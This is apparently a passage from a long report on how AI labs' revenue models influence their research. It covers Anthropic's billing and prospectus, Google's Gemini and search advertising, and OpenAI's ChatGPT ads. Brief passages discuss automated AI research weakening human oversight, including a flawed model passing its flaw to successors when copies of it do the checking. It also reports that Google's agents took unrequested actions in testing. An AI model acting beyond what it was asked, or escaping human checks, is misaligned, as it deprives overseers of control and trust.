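At first, Anthropic mainly sold API access to its models, and customers had to build their own products around them. In February 2025, it released Claude Code as a research preview. Claude Code turns a developer's description of a bug or new feature into tested changes ready for review. Customers could now use millions of tokens without building anything themselves. OpenAI released comparable agents that April and May, so Anthropic's head start was only a few months.

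Cowork, a research preview from January 2026, applies the same approach to office work. It reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. Anthropic states in the prospectus that people took up Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage, but they don't spend much on it yet. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. After a $20 seat fee, that leaves at most $55 for usage, which would buy 2.75 million Opus 5.5 output tokens if spent on nothing else. An agent that works on a large codebase every day can use far more tokens.

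In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Users can now ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. This makes flat subscriptions riskier for Anthropic, because a few customers can run agents around the clock for a fixed monthly fee.

The company had already started to limit that risk by announcing a billing change, effective June 15, 2026, for subscribers who run Claude through automated scripts and pipelines. Their automated work, which isn't limited by the length of a person's working day, would draw on a separate monthly credit at full API prices. Developers who typed instructions to Claude Code themselves would stay on the flat plan. Anthropic also began selling infrastructure for running agents. Its Managed Agents service costs $0.08 per active hour, plus the price of tokens. Running an agent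 for 24 hours adds $1.92, so tokens still make up most of the bill for any demanding task.

Morningstar's analyst expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions altogether. The company's revenue has been moving the other way.

### The prospectus figures

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, with results through June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent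 in the third, while costs rose sharply.

The table divides revenue by how customers paid. The third-quarter row is the nine-month total less the first half, so it is approximate.

| Period | Usage-based | Subscriptions | Subscription share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 22% |
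| First nine months of 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Subscriptions have grown slightly faster than usage-based sales. This is probably partly because Claude Code and Cowork give people a reason to pay for a plan, but the prospectus figures do not break down revenue by product.

At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. They spent about $2.2 million each on average and supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue for that period. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much, so most of the growth came from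 customers the company already had.

Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers is falling. In 2025 two customers each supplied 12 percent of revenue, according to Reuters figures in QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10 percent, and the top five together supplied about a quarter. Their share was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half. Anthropic's researchers now have more than one or two major customers to satisfy, but the average top-five customer still spends more than a million Max subscribers combined.

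### Who pays for usage

Usage-based revenue and enterprise revenue are easy to confuse because press accounts put each at roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Kahn attributes all of the usage-based income in the first half to enterprise customers, and Morningstar's analyst gives a similar figure for the enterprise share. But hobbyists with API keys also pay by the token, as do subscribers who buy extra usage after reaching their plan's limit, while employers pay a flat fee for team seats.

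Spending per customer is a better guide to who is buying. About 40 million customers spent less than $100,000 each, and together they supplied 26 percent of revenue. They spent an average of about $230 a year, slightly less than the price of twelve months of Claude Pro, so most of them are probably individuals. The group also includes small firms, so individuals who buy directly from Anthropic supply at most about a quarter of its revenue.

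However, some of the large customers resell Claude to individuals. The Information, as cited by QbitAI, reported that investors guessed the two biggest buyers in 2025 were Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but neither company has confirmed this. Both products offer Claude alongside rival models, and many of their users are programmers who pay for their own subscriptions. Anthropic records the tokens these programmers use as sales to a business.

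Anthropic can face consumer incentives indirectly, through companies that resell Claude in their own products. A company that charges its users a flat fee wants Claude to finish in fewer tokens. A company that sells a chat companion may want longer conversations, which also earn Anthropic more. The available figures don't show how much revenue comes from either kind of reseller.

### Coding, long tasks and the products Anthropic left out

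Anthropic has focused its research on the work that uses the most tokens. Sacra's list of Anthropic's products includes coding agents, a security reviewer for large codebases, tools that let agents use other software, and a design tool for prototypes and page layouts. The list includes no model for generating photographs or video, so Anthropic had no equivalent of Sora, which OpenAI closed.

This research pays because every improvement in reliability lets Anthropic sell larger jobs to the same customer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under study. A model that loses track of its task after an hour cannot do such a job. At Opus 5.5's list prices, 210 million tokens would cost a customer between $840 and $4,200, depending on the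 mix of input and output.

Anthropic also has to improve its models often. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter partly to users' dislike of three successive Opus models, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and to a strong rival from OpenAI. A research project that would take three years to improve a model must compete for computing power with work on a release due next season.

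Revenue explains only some of Anthropic's choices. The company runs its own life-sciences laboratory even though it has reported no significant revenue from scientific research. Amodei described his hopes for AI scientists in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the laboratory fits those hopes better than it fits present demand. The founders would probably have favored coding even without paying customers, because a model that writes good code can help build its successor. Neither the founders' plans nor the largest customers gave the company much reason to develop video generation.

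### The plan to automate AI development

Anthropic states in its prospectus that customers on its developer platform get the same components its own staff use to build applications. Customers thus pay for improvements to tools that also speed up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz found that the core of the company's business plan is AI that improves AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. At double speed, a year brings one extra year of progress, and by simple division AI supplied nine or ten months of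 it.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. AI can also help most easily with tasks that have clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That reason is partly commercial, and the redactions prevent readers from checking a finding that matters for public safety.

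The plan matters for safety because it could shorten the time available to find problems. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors. If each round takes less time than the last, tests designed for one model may be out of date before staff finish them. AI would also be doing more of the work that people need to check. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successors if other copies of the model did most of the checking.

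Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company says its models are not close to doing that.

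The company changed its position within days:

- On November 2 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 9 it published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, and judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.
- On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

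The last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The decision may have become public so quickly because securities law entitles investors to know about material risks.

Evaluators disagree about whether Anthropic should have acted earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's August report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the required doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed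 the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded after reading the later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by then. The dispute is over a small difference in a speed-up that nobody can measure precisely, which is a reason to prepare before the estimate reaches a doubling.

Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from people and models. It has not promised to slow down alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if its rivals did too.

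Its revenue makes that position easier to understand. Usage-based sales did not create the race between labs, but they increase the income a lab could lose by dropping out. A lab that earns four fifths of its income from models less than six months old would risk much of that income if it stopped releasing new ones while others continued. If every lab stopped, customers would have less reason to leave.

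### Does billing by the token reward waste?

Anthropic earns money from unnecessary tokens too, so its incentive to waste them may be strong. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers, excluding the development of new models, at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If the figure is right, most of the price of an unnecessary token would be profit before research and other expenses.

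By June 2026, American companies were in an "AI sticker shock phase," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Hours after Anthropic filed to go public, Altman called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far, though he had an obvious interest in drawing attention to it. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that AI had not delivered the expected value. These complaints do not show that Claude wasted tokens, since a company can also overspend by giving an efficient agent work that is not worth doing.

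A better test is whether the same task costs less from one model to the next. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A lab that wanted to pad its bills would not have released that model. But the figure is the company's own, from a document meant to attract investors, and it combines the price of a token with the number of tokens used. If the price of a token had fallen by 20 percent, for example, the model would have needed to use 25 percent fewer tokens to produce the rest of the saving. If the whole saving came from price, the figure would not show whether the model wasted fewer tokens.

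When the cost per task falls by 40 percent, a customer has to run 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Assuming the same usage, Anthropic's price cuts between the second and third quarters lowered third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or about 3 percent. Without the cuts, that usage would have increased revenue by about 52 percent instead of 47. Usage would probably have grown less at the old prices, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

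Scarce computing capacity also weakened the incentive to waste tokens. When a lab has no spare chips, longer answers to one customer take capacity from another, and the lab sells roughly the same number of tokens either way. A model that needs fewer tokens for each task lets the lab serve more customers. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter, so it had reason to make Claude use fewer tokens even without complaints. That reason would disappear if Anthropic had more capacity than its customers could use.

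Customers who can compare models by cost per finished task are therefore fairly well protected against waste. Large software companies can run the same job on Claude and on GPT and compare the bills. An office that uses Cowork to prepare reports may have no such comparison, and its staff may never see the token count. Waste would be hardest to notice in offices like this, where Anthropic also expects much of its growth.

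### Short notice, fixed commitments and rival customers

Anthropic has committed to far more spending than its customers have. By early November, it had signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could make that year's payments even if sales stopped growing.

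The commitments are harder to meet in later years. About $447 billion falls due before 2031. After the first $70 billion is paid, the rest averages about $116 billion a year, 45 percent above Anthropic's run rate in October. The company says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This pressure favors research that will soon improve a product over research of uncertain value.

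Anthropic could cancel about a fifth of an earlier total of at least $518 billion in commitments, according to figures in QbitAI. Willison (2026) quotes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's minimum payment at any time is closer to $4 billion. But this also means Anthropic could lose the capacity at short notice, and SpaceX's xAI unit is a competitor. Flexible capacity also tends to cost more. Short-term computing that Anthropic bought in the third quarter helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, although a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations was large enough to account for the loss by itself.

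Anthropic has tried to lock in customers by offering cheaper tokens to those who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Its contracted but not yet recognized revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. Forrester advises customers to resist such contracts. Companies that can switch when a rival releases a better model have good reason to follow that advice, and their freedom to leave gives Anthropic a reason to keep improving Claude.

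Anthropic increasingly sells products that compete with those of its own customers, which also gives some of them a reason to leave that better models cannot remove. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which gives it an alternative to paying Anthropic for every request. A new application can give Anthropic a direct relationship with users but drive away a customer that already serves them. Anthropic likewise buys from a competitor. Google has invested in Anthropic and is due to provide it with about $121 billion of cloud computing, while selling Gemini to the same customers.

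## Google: Gemini inside products people already use

Google had billions of users before it had a chatbot, so it could offer Gemini to people who had never looked for a chatbot. In Search, Gemini generates AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary links, and powers AI Mode, a conversational version of Search that Google opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025. Google also builds Gemini into Chrome, Workspace and Android, sells it to businesses through Google Cloud, and offers a separate Gemini app that competes with ChatGPT. Google is therefore pursuing consumer and enterprise strategies at once, and its older search advertising business supports both.

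### How many people use Gemini

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app on its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). By July 2026 the app had 950 million, and in August it passed a billion, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*.

OpenAI counts weekly users, and had about 1.2 billion in early October. Google counts anyone who opens Gemini at least once a month, so the app is probably further behind ChatGPT than the two figures suggest. Gemini has been catching up, though. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore of how many prompts Americans send to seven AI assistants. Gemini's share rose from 17 to 30 percent between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Prompts are a better measure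 of use than monthly visitors, but Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error.

Developer use has grown faster. In October 2026, customers' software sent and received nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

### What earns the money

Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 25 percent from a year earlier. The table combines figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026). The subscriptions row subtracts advertising from Google's consumer revenue, using totals from 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results.

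| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and related advertising | $63.4 billion | 12% | 50% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.2 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Advertising on partner sites | $7.5 billion | 1% | 6% |
| Subscriptions, platforms and devices | $14.3 billion | 11% | 11% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 24% |

Search still supplies half of Alphabet's revenue, but most of the profit growth now comes from Google Cloud. Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, an increase equal to about four fifths of the rise in Alphabet's total operating profit. Managers attributed the growth mainly to AI infrastructure and AI products, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call.

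None of these rows shows Gemini separately. Rijo points out that Alphabet gave no figures for paying AI subscribers, Gemini app revenue or daily use. Its subscription revenue includes YouTube Premium and Google One, which led the growth to 300 million paid subscriptions in 2025, so a rise in that row could come from people who subscribed to see fewer ads on YouTube, not to use AI.

The token count allows a rough guess at API sales. At 32 billion tokens a minute, customers would use about 4.2 quadrillion in a quarter. At an assumed average price of $1 per million, that would come to $4.2 billion, or about a seventh of Google Cloud's revenue. The assumed price could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Even so, renting out computing power and selling other cloud services probably earn Google considerably more than selling access to its models does.

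### AI answers and clicks on ads

Google charges for most search ads by the click. A summary that fully answers a question gives people less reason to click on anything, including an ad. A conversation can also replace several separate searches that might each have carried ads. But someone who describes a camping trip in three sentences tells an advertiser more about what they want than someone who types "tent", so the remaining clicks may be worth more. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that searches in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary ones.

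So far the losses appear to outweigh the gains. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts in October that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search and that this had contributed to slower growth. Search revenue grew by 17 percent in the second quarter, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and by 12 percent in the third. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row. Managers also blamed exchange rates and changes in advertising by some industries, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown AI Mode caused.

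Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that the slowdown came entirely from slower growth in clicks, while the price per click kept rising at the same rate. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8 percent in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4 percent, which together produce the 12 percent growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11 percent and prices rose 4 percent, which implies that clicks grew by around 12 or 13 percent in the first half.

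This happened while the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Pichai did not give the rate, but if it was above 8 percent, people clicked on fewer ads per search than a year earlier. (The click count also covers ads in Gmail, Maps and Google Play, so the comparison is approximate.)

Google's search revenue can grow more slowly than the number of searches if searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones. Suppose an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one, and AI Mode's share of all searches doubles in a year from 10 to 20 percent. Average revenue per search then falls by about 5 percent. If the number of searches rises by 18 percent, revenue rises by only about 12 percent.

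Google might not have earned more without AI Mode. Some of those users might have taken their questions to ChatGPT, earning Google nothing. People may also use AI Mode for questions that few advertisers care about, such as homework help, which would have earned little in ordinary search too. Separating these effects would take an A/B test that withholds AI answers from some users for months, which only Google could run.

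The shortfall is manageable for a company of Alphabet's size. Search would have brought in about $2.8 billion more in the third quarter if it had kept growing at 17 percent, while Google Cloud's revenue rose by more than five times that amount. Investors were more worried, and on October 29 Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent, their largest one-day drop since the company went public in 2004.

### Placing ads in AI answers

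Pichai describes Google's method as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", and compares it to the move to mobile phones more than a decade ago. By autumn 2026, monetization was well under way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Google was showing ads with more AI Overviews and AI Mode searches, and that it extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in the week of the results. In the United States, it was also introducing multi-turn ads, which can appear as a conversation goes on.

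Multi-turn ads may give Google more reason to keep users searching. A traditional search ad earns money when the user leaves for an advertiser's site, so Google has little to gain from keeping people on the results page. In a conversation, each new question is another chance to show an ad. Google will still want a click at the end, but it no longer loses much if the user asks ten questions first. Google is also working on the purchase itself, with payment standards for AI agents and a shopping cart that works across stores.

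The Gemini app has followed a different policy. Google has repeatedly said over the past year or two that it has no plans for advertising there, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini*. In early December 2026, a job listing cast doubt on that position. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom, with finding the listing, and reports that Google wants systems that analyze conversations for commercial opportunities and choose matching ads, based partly on chat history. Google has no launch date and could still abandon the product, so the listing shows an intention but not yet a change of policy.

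Competition explains the timing better than money alone, because Alphabet could afford to run Gemini without ads. If a Gemini user costs as much to serve as a free ChatGPT user, about $5 a year by Kaiser and Schulze's estimate, a billion of them cost $5 billion a year. Alphabet's operating profit was eight times that in the third quarter alone. But Google risked losing users if it introduced ads while ChatGPT had none, and that risk has been smaller since ChatGPT began showing them in February 2026. On October 9, Google also limited free users to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they had before. Google gave no reason, but a cheaper model would reduce the cost of serving free users with or without ads.

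### Cheap models, chips and cameras

Small savings per answer add up when Google serves AI answers to everyone who searches. Cutting the cost of an answer by a tenth of a cent saves $1 billion for every trillion answers. Pichai told analysts that more efficient versions of the new Gemini 4 models were on the way, partly so that billions of people could use them. Google is developing some of them by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI also needs cheap models for its free users, but Google has a further reason, because a search that used to cost very little now often includes a written answer.

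The same need favors Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google can design a chip around the models it expects to run, and it avoids the profit margin that the chipmaker Nvidia adds to finished chips, though partners such as Broadcom still earn a margin for helping to develop TPUs. Google first used TPUs to supply its own services. It now also sells TPU systems for installation in customers' data centers and expects much higher revenue from them in 2027. Google has to buy the parts before customers pay, which was one reason Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter, although $51.4 billion of capital spending was a much larger one.

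Google has its own chips but is still short of computing power. Pichai said that demand for Gemini 4 Argon, released in mid-October, grew quickly even though Google could not meet all of it. The company also planned to use more computing from outside suppliers in the fourth quarter, which would somewhat reduce its cloud profits.

Gemini also has to handle the different kinds of input people use in Search and on their phones. About one in five AI Mode searches involves speech, images or documents, and 63 percent of the Gemini app's users speak to it. This gives Google a commercial reason to train multimodal models, which work with sound and images as well as text. Anthropic's business customers gave it much less reason to do so.

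Google's distribution explains only some of its work. At the end of October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, whose strengths are cybersecurity and long tasks, and gave it first to a small group of trusted security specialists. Pichai said Google's Chrome, advertising and search teams had shipped 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors while using Argon. He also said he expected AI to speed up the development of later models over the next 12 months. Anthropic has much the same plan, though its mix of revenue is very different. The two companies probably share it because they are competing for the lead and hold similar beliefs about where AI is going.

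### How free is Google DeepMind?

Large profits can pay for research that has no product. Google DeepMind's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of the lab's researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A company that relied on $20 subscriptions would have struggled to fund such work for years. In October 2026 Google still had money for projects that were far from having customers, such as Genie 4, a model that simulates interactive worlds in which robots and agents can train.

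AlphaFold is weak evidence about the present because the lab developed it before Gemini existed. Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71 percent in a year to $7.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 12 cents for every dollar of search revenue. The faster these costs grow relative to the business that pays for them, the more managers will want products in return.

Two job listings at Google DeepMind illustrate the mixture of research and product work. *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values, DeepMind* is for someone to study foundational questions about ethics and highly capable AI, a post that no product team would need. The same listing describes the lab as a place where "long-term ambitious research can flourish" and its work as speeding up products for billions of users. The other listing is for a director of engineering to work on advertising in the Gemini app.

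That location matters more than the job itself, because Google already has a large advertising division that could have built the system. If the lab that trains Gemini also builds the ads, the people who decide how the model behaves will work alongside people whose success depends on advertising revenue, and the two groups may share data and targets. This is the most direct way revenue could influence research, and until now it has been easier to see at OpenAI.

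The listing does not show that Google has moved any biologists to work on ads. Science projects would more likely lose computing power than staff, since Google has to ration computing power just as Anthropic does. Google's profits let it buy more chips than its rivals can, but while chips remain scarce it still has to choose which projects get them.

### Use without choosing

People usually choose to open ChatGPT or Claude, but many encounter Gemini because they typed a question into Google. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, says AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming a single product, which will make it harder to distinguish people who chose to use Gemini from those who were just searching. Google has no built-in setting that turns the AI features off. The main way to avoid them is a filter that shows only web links, which users have to know about.

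This weakens the usual measures of engagement. A chat app gains users when people decide to try it, but AI Overviews may reach more searches because Google decided to show them more often. The number of searches may also rise either because the answers are good or because poor answers force people to ask again. The Gemini app's figures are more useful than those from Search for judging a model, though some people use the app because it conveniently came with their phone.

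Google could learn more by removing the AI Mode button from the search bar and measuring how many people still look for the feature. On October 30 one user reported that the button had vanished in a private Chrome window. Schwartz could not reproduce this and Google did not comment, so Rijo is cautious about calling it a test. Google has been indecisive about how far to push AI Mode. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that it would become the default, and two days later said he hadn't meant that it was replacing the main search page.

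Putting Gemini inside existing products can still serve users well. Most people never change a default, and a good summary saves them the time of opening links. The danger is that Google has less need to find out whether the summary is good. A ChatGPT user who gets bad answers can stop opening the app, but a person who dislikes AI Overviews has to learn to avoid them or give up Google Search.

Google asks for more explicit consent where a mistake would cost the user money. In November 2026 it extended a trial version of Gemini that can order food and rides. The trial is now open to adults in Britain, India and Japan who own certain Pixel and Galaxy phones. Gemini operates the apps inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Alphabet has reason to be careful, since it said in its quarterly filing that its agents had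 sometimes done things in testing that nobody had requested.

Regulators also limit this strategy. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the third quarter over Android terms that led phone makers to pre-install Google Search and Chrome. It also recorded a $1 billion charge for two fines, which it has appealed, under the Digital Markets Act, a European law on large platforms. The Android case began long before Gemini but concerned the same advantage that Google now uses to distribute its AI. If Google eventually offers European users a choice of assistants, it may do so for legal reasons, even if it presents the change as a matter of user preference.

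### A stake in Anthropic

Google also earns money when its rival Anthropic succeeds, both from its stake in the company and from the $121 billion of computing it is due to supply. If all of that computing counts toward Google Cloud's $561 billion of contracted work, Anthropic accounts for more than a fifth of the total.

Alphabet gained $99 billion on its holdings in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网. That was more than twice its operating profit in the following quarter. It lost $8.7 billion on such holdings in that later quarter. These gains come mainly from increases in the value of the shares, so Google can't spend them on chips unless it sells.

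These ties give Google a hedge. If businesses prefer Claude to Gemini, Google loses sales of its own model but gains as a supplier and shareholder. If people prefer to ask questions in Search, it gains from advertising. Google must also choose how to divide scarce capacity, because a TPU running Claude cannot also run Gemini. It has committed much computing to Anthropic while short of computing for its own newest model. Google would not have done that if it cared only about Gemini's position, but it might have if it also wanted steady income from its data centers.

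Because Google pursues both strategies, it is a poor test of how either one affects a lab. A new coding model could be a response to cloud customers or an attempt to speed up research, and a cheaper model could be meant for Search or for developers. Google gets its clearest commercial signals from Search, where it can compare the revenue from an AI answer with the revenue from a page of links.

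## Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's refusal of it

Google has sold ads beside search results for more than two decades, but OpenAI had to introduce them into a product that people knew without ads. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In December 2025 there were reports that OpenAI's models might favor sponsored content in their answers. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that ads were coming and published rules that addressed this fear.

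### The January rules

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), signed by Simo, limits ads to adults on the Free and Go tiers. It promises that users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads or pay for a plan without them. It also makes three promises about how OpenAI will run the business:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they always appear separately with a label.
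- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

During the test, OpenAI also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and from accounts it believed belonged to people under 18.

These promises are narrower than they may sound. Advertisers can't see a user's chats, but OpenAI's own ad system can use them. Time spent is only one measure of engagement, so a team could try to make people return more often or send more messages without breaking the rule as written. Free users can avoid ads by paying for an ad-free plan or by turning ads off, but according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, those who turn them off get fewer messages a day.

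### From one country to 89

After the American launch on February 9, OpenAI added eight countries in six months, including Canada, Britain, Brazil and Japan. It then announced 31 European countries at once in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The total reached 63 countries by September 24, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026), and 89 by late October.

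OpenAI first sold ads to a small group of advertisers, but in May it opened a self-service tool and let advertisers bid per click. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers. Most campaigns by then were priced per click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

The same announcement put the advertising run rate at $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports two later figures that Friar, the finance chief, gave in early December. The table compares each of the three figures with OpenAI's total run rate at about the same time.

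| Time in 2026 | Advertising run rate | Total run rate | Advertising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | $1 billion | About $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | About $50 billion | 4% |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | About $50 billion | 6% |

The last figure probably overstates the usual share, because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday. If revenue rose steadily between the three dates and the Cyber Monday pace lasts through December, OpenAI will earn a little under $1 billion from ads in 2026 as a whole. That is less than 3 percent of its projected total revenue of $35 billion, and well below the $2.5 billion goal given in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

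OpenAI's goal for 2030 is $100 billion in advertising revenue, more than a third of the $280 billion in total revenue it was aiming for that year. In January, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked whether voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to the business. Advertising isn't central yet, at 6 percent of revenue, so 2026 has been a fairly easy test of those safeguards.

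### How the system chooses an ad

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy for a first marathon. One system writes the answer while another looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the second system works:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit.
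2. A language model trained for this job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's policies, fall outside the advertiser's targeting or budget, or repeat another ad.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check can still drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Another model writes a neutral introduction for the ad. Advertisers can help with the matching by describing the conversations where they want their ads to appear, but these "context hints" do not guarantee placement. If personalization is on, the system can also use information from the user's other ChatGPT activity.

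OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the textbook version of this auction, the highest bid does not always win. If one shoe shop bids $4 a click and another bids $3, but users are expected to click on the first shop's ad once in 100 views and on the second's twice, the second shop wins. At those bids, 100 views would bring in $4 from the first shop and $6 from the second. The winner pays $2 a click, just enough to match its rival. An advertiser whose ad few people want to click has to bid much more to bring in as much money, so OpenAI has a financial reason to show relevant ads.

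ChatGPT's ad system has its own services, models and code, so a fault there does not delay the answer. According to Stellar Moments, which summarized an OpenAI podcast on the subject, the model that writes the answer receives no information about the ad unless the user presses a button to ask about it.

### What the separation leaves open

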